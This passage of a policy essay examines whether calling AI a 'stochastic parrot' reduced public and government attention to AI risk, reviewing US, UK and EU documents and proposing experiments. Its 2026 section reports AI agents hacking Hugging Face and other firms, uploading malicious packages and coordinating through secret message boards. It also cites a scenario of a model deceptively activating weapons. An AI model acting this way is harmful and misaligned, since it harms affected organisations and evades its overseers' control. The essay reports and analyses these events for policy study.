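None of these studies gave people the argument that AI does not understand and then measured what they thought it could do, how much they feared it and how far they relied on it. An experiment that did so would need to separate the two denials that people so often confuse. Researchers could write four short texts about the same AI agent, identical except in what they say about its abilities and its experience, and give each participant one at random:

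| | Able to plan and finish long tasks | Only continues text and soon goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **May have experiences** | A capable agent that might feel something | A feeble program that might feel something |
| **Has no experiences** | A capable agent with nothing going on inside | A feeble program with nothing going on inside |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of denying that AI has a mind, and comparing the columns would show the effect of denying that it has an ability. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, to show whether any of the other texts changed what people already believed.

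1. After reading, people would estimate whether AI could do particular things within two years, such as running a small business or breaking into a hospital's computers. This would show whether a text that only denies experience also lowers their estimate of ability.
2. They would then rate several dangers separately, including loss of control, criminal misuse and bad advice.
3. They would answer a set of questions with advice from a real chatbot that is sometimes wrong. The researchers would count how often people followed the wrong advice and how often they ignored the right advice. Trust that falls equally in both cases is no improvement.
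4. A month later they would answer the same questions again, since an effect that fades overnight is unlikely to influence how anyone votes.

The experiment would have to be large. If *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by how much individual answers typically vary (the standard deviation), then an experiment needs roughly

*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Suppose people rate the danger on a seven-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, *d* is 0.2 and each group needs about 400 people. To detect half that difference, each group needs about 1,600. Since each row and each column combines two texts, about 3,200 people would be enough to test both denials at the smaller size, plus those in the fifth group. Hoes and Gilardi managed more than three times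 that number, so cost is not much of an excuse.

The results could count against either side. If people who read that AI has no experiences also concluded that it couldn't break into a hospital's computers, this would support the complaint that arguments about mind make the public underrate what machines can do. If they still expected a break-in and feared it just as much, the complaint would be wrong about readers, though some columnists might still be making the mistake themselves. If they feared a break-in less but still expected it, they would have accepted Searle's inference that a machine without motives isn't dangerous.

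## Did the dismissals reduce political attention to AI risk?

Officials usually have to write down why they give a danger a high or low priority, so their reasoning is easier to check than the public's. Since 2016, governments that gave little attention to severe AI risk have mostly said that it was decades away, that current systems lacked particular abilities, or that strict rules would make their country lose its lead over rivals. The argument that machines don't understand appears more often in lobbying and political magazines than in government documents. These documents show which arguments officials were willing to make officially, but not necessarily what persuaded them, since an official who thinks chatbots lack understanding may prefer to write that the danger is decades away.

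### The White House in 2016

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* advised Barack Obama's government that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, reasoned that private-sector experts agreed AI as versatile as a person was at least decades away, and that the best policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it said, the government should address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on more capable systems.

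Neither reason requires a view on whether machines understand. The council defined general AI as a system that shows "apparently intelligent behavior" at a human level across all cognitive tasks, which leaves open Searle's question of whether such a system understands anything. It came closest to that question in a footnote about capability, where it warned readers not to infer broad intelligence from success at one task.

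The council was more confident about timing than its own evidence allowed. In its covering letter, it called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, but also cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought such AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Anyone who accepts those odds for a date 24 years away can hardly call human-level AI very unlikely within 20.

The argument that the policies are the same either way also has a gap. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and prevents a loss *L*, but only if the fears are justified, which has probability *p*. On average it is worth buying if

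*pL* > *c*

A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss, *p*, is above 0.1 per cent. The council was right only if no precaution like this existed. An international agreement on superintelligence might be one, since it would take years to negotiate and do little about today's privacy problems. Hibbard, who had replied to Searle two years earlier, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on openness.

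Before the council reported, the White House asked for public comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints some of the ones about safety. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, and so "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is". The Chamber's members had an interest in this conclusion because they would have had to comply with any new rules. Lewis made much the same argument ten years later.

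The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also dismissed superintelligence, but based its argument on what machines could do. It said that successes such as Watson had created a "false perception" that machines had general, human-level intelligence. In the same submission, the association still wanted more done about AI that people could not supervise. It asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions.

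The council's discussion of general AI includes the experts' long timelines but not the Chamber's argument about sentience. Long timelines were a common theme that year. At one of the White House workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said general AI could be dealt with later and that jobs and privacy should come first. Obama told *Wired* that if general AI took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming.

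### Two reports from the House of Lords

The UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*. The committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Citing evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, it reported "little to no progress" towards general AI. It defined general AI as a machine "able to think, or at least simulate convincingly" everything the human intellect can do. Since a convincing simulation would meet this definition, the committee's low estimate of the danger did not depend on denying that machines have minds.

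Their view of progress was reasonable at the time, two months before OpenAI described its first GPT model, but it soon became outdated. They wanted the government to address prejudice in training data, systems nobody could explain, and companies that controlled too much data. They opposed new AI-specific laws at that stage but called for a global summit to agree on norms, five years before Britain held one.

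In February 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee called concern about existential risk "exaggerated" and said that it must not distract policymakers. It considered it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten.

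Their evidence was mostly about abilities that AI lacked. Stuart Russell told them that language models could not construct and carry out long-term plans, which a machine would seem to need to overcome human resistance. But he also said he couldn't be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. His evidence supports the claim that the danger had not arrived, but gives little reason to call concern about it exaggerated.

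The committee took smaller disasters seriously. It thought a catastrophe, such as one that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain, was unlikely within three years, but noted that there were no agreed warning signs. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and called reliance on companies' voluntary promises naïve. It also described agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacks. Research suggested that none existed yet, but the committee would not rule out a sudden advance.

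About two and a half years later, AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Nobody died, so the forecast about catastrophe may still prove right, but the agents had one of the abilities that the committee's worst-case scenarios depended on.

A UK Parliament transcript records a witness telling committee members that no "form of universal intelligence" can ever dominate. The witness made this philosophical point while explaining why attempts to program language by rules had failed. The committee did not include it among its reasons for discounting existential risk.

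### Brussels and Bletchley Park

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It assigned obligations according to a system's intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. A model with no single purpose was outside this scheme until someone built it into a product with a listed use. The omission resulted from how the Commission classified risk, and the draft took no position on whether machines understand.

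EU governments began adding provisions on general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament proposed much stricter ones after ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models, arguing that the risk lay in how people applied AI. Their resistance had a clear commercial motive. They worried about European competitiveness, and Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both built such models, had lobbied against the rules.

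The final Act, adopted in 2024, covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", including testing and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

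so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ and falls below the line. One with 200 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. The amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, but regulators can count calculations without agreeing on what meaning is.

In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said control was a problem partly because people did not fully understand what the models could do.

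The British government quickly turned its attention to severe AI risk. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a new taskforce began in April 2023 to build up Britain's own AI capability. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. The phrase "stochastic parrot" was at its most fashionable that same year, so its popularity did not prevent a government response, though it might have made the response smaller.

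### Competition as a reason for calm

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that regulation would kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, an argument that assumes AI is powerful. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was also mainly about winning a race, but it acknowledged that people poorly understood the inner workings of the most advanced models. It proposed research on controlling these models and tests for national security risks.

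President Donald Trump's statements about AI risk varied in 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

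British politicians were also divided. In December 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" despite considerable uncertainty. In January Lord Fairfax warned the Lords that there might be only five years to protect humanity from extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The same month, Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind definition that ranks AI in five levels against human abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). When others raised general AI in February, Lord Ranger replied that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and that Britain's small AI companies were in a global battle "right here, right now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

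| Document or speaker | Priority for severe risk | Main stated reason | Did it rest on lack of understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Low | Decades away; same policies either way | No |
| House of Lords, 2018 | Low | Little progress towards general AI | No |
| Draft EU AI Act, 2021 | No rules for general-purpose models | Rules follow intended purpose | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | High | Powerful models that people cannot fully predict | No |
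| House of Lords, 2024 | Low for extinction, higher for catastrophe | Missing abilities; long timelines; other priorities | Only in the sense of missing abilities |
| Final EU AI Act, 2024 | High for the largest models | Capability, estimated from computing | No |
| Vance, 2025 | Low | Cost of regulation; competition | No |
| Trump, 2026 | Changeable | Competition with China | Not in the reasons reported |

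### What the critics asked for

People who deny that AI understands have also asked legislators for more regulation. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrots paper, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that developers were overlooking the harm that could come from technology that "could never truly understand human life" (Mitchell 2024, *Oversight of AI*). In 2015, she had shown an AI system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was.

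Mitchell asked for research on how training data affects a model's behaviour, documents that auditors could inspect, legal remedies for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers. She also thought that the solutions to present harms and existential risk were largely the same, and used this argument to ask for action on both. The White House had used a similar argument in 2016 to set superintelligence aside.

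Mitchell's example of an existential danger was a model that activates weapons while giving deceptive explanations. She thought this most likely if the training data contained something similar, so she wanted developers to test which data produces which behaviour, starting with small models and gradually increasing their size. Such tests are sensible but limited, because training by reward can produce behaviour that no example demonstrated. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, and the Hugging Face agents used a new exploit. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can produce something unlike anything in its data, but her case for protecting whistleblowers doesn't depend on the answer.

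The parrots paper reached policymakers mainly as evidence of bias. The 2024 Lords committee cited it twice, once for a list of social problems that language models could make worse and once for prejudice in training data. Neither citation is in the part that plays down existential risk. Elsewhere the committee wrote that language models are built around "probability and plausibility" rather than factual accuracy, which is close to the paper's view. The committee used this to explain why models invent answers, then said they can still do a surprisingly wide range of useful work.

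### The quarrel over the American left

The accusation that the parrot argument made people ignore AI is therefore hard to support from government documents. Kagan-Kans (2026) made it against a different group, left-wing American intellectuals, in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay Transformer published in February. He argued that they had adopted an "autocomplete" view, in which a model only guesses the next word, and so thought the question of what AI can do was settled. He wrote that if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except expose it, and perhaps not even that if the financial bubble will burst by itself.

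His main evidence was quotations. *The New Republic* had said that chatbots cannot think or understand language, and *The New York Review of Books* had said that they rearrange fragments of old text. *n+1* had predicted that AI progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". A social media post saying that ChatGPT just autocompletes sentences had more than 70,000 likes.

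Kagan-Kans is most persuasive about how the argument changed as it spread. Bender's claim that a model trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning follows from a theory of what meaning is, so no performance by a model could refute it. Kagan-Kans thinks that people who repeat the claim third-hand believe they are describing what AI can do. They then use it to predict what AI will be able to do, and may fail to prepare for something that is already happening.

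The journalist Garrison Lovely had made a similar complaint from within the left. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, he wrote that the left "isn't seriously engaging with AI" and was giving up a chance to shape it. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* calls the word-guessing description inaccurate, but says that if the description were true, it would be grounds for dismissing the hype. That concedes too much, because a program that guessed words well enough could write working code for a cyberattack.

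The quotations show that prominent writers held the autocomplete view, but not how common it was or whether it reduced anyone's attention to danger. Kagan-Kans did not count articles or compare what people thought before and after reading them. One of his examples is a claim in *The Nation* that AI can't be relied on to learn and develop as a human would, but Patel has made nearly the same complaint while expecting AI to transform the world. Kagan-Kans also cites a finding that 44 per cent of Republican political consultants use AI daily at work, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones. That finding measures use, and people may avoid AI because they fear it.

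Kagan-Kans's exceptions also weaken the charge. He acknowledged that left-of-centre politicians took AI more seriously than the intellectuals did. Senator Bernie Sanders had written in *The Guardian* that Congress was discussing AI "far too little". Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, said that his constituents came to him worried about what AI can do. By this account, the magazines had failed to persuade voters or politicians. Kagan-Kans credited the right with seeing that AI is real, but he thought its policies were often unwise. Vance had shown that believing in AI's power can lead someone to want less regulation.

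Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing more worry than enthusiasm, local campaigns against data centres, support for state AI laws, and the 2023 strikes in which film and television actors and writers demanded limits on AI. This is good evidence that the left was paying attention to AI, but most of it concerns jobs, electricity and copyright, so it doesn't refute the charge that the left neglected loss of control. Merchant's case doesn't rely on the autocomplete view. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would not call AI useless and saw little dispute that it could write code.

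Gita Jackson defended that view in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson argued that repeating a simple calculation billions of times leaves it just as simple, so the models are still pattern-matching machines that can't reason. Deep Blue suggests otherwise, since it beat the world chess champion by repeating simple steps. Jackson's example of failure was counting the Rs in "strawberry". Models had often got this wrong, partly because they receive text as tokens and not letters, but the leading reasoning models had mostly stopped making this mistake by 2026. Jackson also asked who benefits from AI, and a model's ability to count letters doesn't affect the answer. Jutel (2026), in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, similarly objects to the industry as a "monstrous waste of money and resources", which is a complaint about cost and ownership.

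Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, agreed with part of the charge. In *The Critics are Right*, she wrote that anyone working on the left's side of AI policy has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread, and she called it a political liability. But she thought that for politics it "doesn't really matter" whether AI is close to human-level intelligence, because it is already changing society. Her work shows that doubts about AI can coexist with political action, since TechEquity leads more than 40 left-leaning groups campaigning for AI rules in California. She thought the left fails because it talks about governance and economics while the right talks about children, relationships and dignity. She suggested, among other things, that the left talk more about consciousness and what it means to be human, because voters ask about both.

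Seven months after Kagan-Kans quoted *The Nation* as an example of dismissal, the magazine published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Futrelle wrote that AI agents are not living beings and can't feel excitement, though they can certainly act as if they do. He then told readers to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation. The article shows that a left-wing critic could warn about AI risk while still denying that AI has a mind. But it is one article by a different writer, so it doesn't prove that the magazine changed its position.

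### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Salvaggio and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies the effects of automated decisions, have made the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In this view, such talk also benefits AI companies, because a machine that might one day destroy the world sounds more impressive than an unfair hiring program.

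The 2024 Lords committee heard versions of this complaint, some from people with a commercial interest. It cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a lawyer for the claim that existential risk distracts from more immediate dangers, and a company for the claim that it distracts from AI's opportunities. The committee adopted both points. Investors who want lighter rules can therefore also use an argument that campaigners make on behalf of people harmed by unfair AI systems.

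British spending gives the accusation some support. The AI Safety Institute was to receive about £400 million, a thousand times the £400,000 for a government competition to make AI fairer. In 2023 ministers also closed two advisory bodies with wider interests in AI, though they said they wanted more agility. But the Institute's money covered several years and its work was to include harm to society, and the government separately announced £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee worried mainly that safety was displacing business growth and the adoption of AI. The committee's figures don't show that money for fairness fell because money for safety rose.

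Other evidence counts against the accusation that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Erich Grunewald looked at legislation, internet searches, and the followings and funding of people working on present harms in 2023, and found little sign that attention to extinction had drawn attention or support away from present harms. The final EU AI Act lists loss of human control and harmful bias in the same passage on systemic risk. Governments have limited time, so one subject can displace another in a particular office or week, but showing that this happened would require evidence from that office.

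### The events of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face did more to change the political debate than any argument about meaning. Futrelle describes further reports over the summer that Anthropic's agents had broken into four other companies and Meta's into one. In late August, a 91-page independent report revealed that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards to coordinate the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of its authors, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

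In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two more researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements prompted new demands for regulation in Washington. They carried weight because they came from AI company insiders, and Coxon's accusation concerned the companies' conduct.

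Investigators read the agents' messages and traced which systems the agents had entered, even though nobody had settled whether the agents understood anything. Seth and Patel were still arguing about that question, but the investigators could establish what the agents did without deciding whether the agents meant to do it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The newsletter that had published Kagan-Kans judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. It still thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it.

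The speed of the change suggests that years of hearing AI described as a parrot did not stop politicians from responding to evidence of danger. The argument could still have delayed their response. If it had persuaded some of them to ignore AI between 2021 and 2025, a dramatic break-in could have overcome its influence in 2026, but governments would have lost those years.

### What a causal test would need

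A test would have to measure whether officials who heard the argument that AI lacks real understanding did less about AI risk than they would have otherwise. Elected officials can take part in experiments of this kind. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen Brazilian mayors a short session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The mayors' municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

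The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. Researchers could send half of them a briefing on recent AI incidents, and the other half the same briefing with the argument that AI understands nothing added to it. They would then record who sponsored bills, attended hearings or asked for more information. If a share *p* of legislators would normally act and each group has *n* members, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is roughly

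√[16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With *p* at 20 per cent and 3,700 people in each group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is 2.6 percentage points. Legislators talk to each other, however, so some would hear the argument from colleagues in the other group. Assigning whole states to one briefing or the other would reduce this problem, but with 50 states the researchers might detect only large effects.

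To study past decisions, researchers could compare committees that heard sceptical witnesses with similar committees that did not. Suppose the committees that heard sceptics went from asking 10 questions about severe risk a year to 12, while the others went from 10 to 20. The sceptics might have prevented eight questions a year, or the committees that invited them might have been less worried to begin with, since committees choose their witnesses. To tell which, researchers would need to know what committee members thought before the hearings.

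Researchers would also have to count each danger separately, because the 2024 Lords report gave extinction a lower priority but called for mandatory tests for catastrophic risks. Drafts and letters could be more revealing than any count. For example, if an early draft of the 2016 White House report had recommended action on superintelligence, and an official had crossed out that recommendation with a note citing what the Chamber of Commerce said about sentience, that would be direct evidence that the argument changed a policy.
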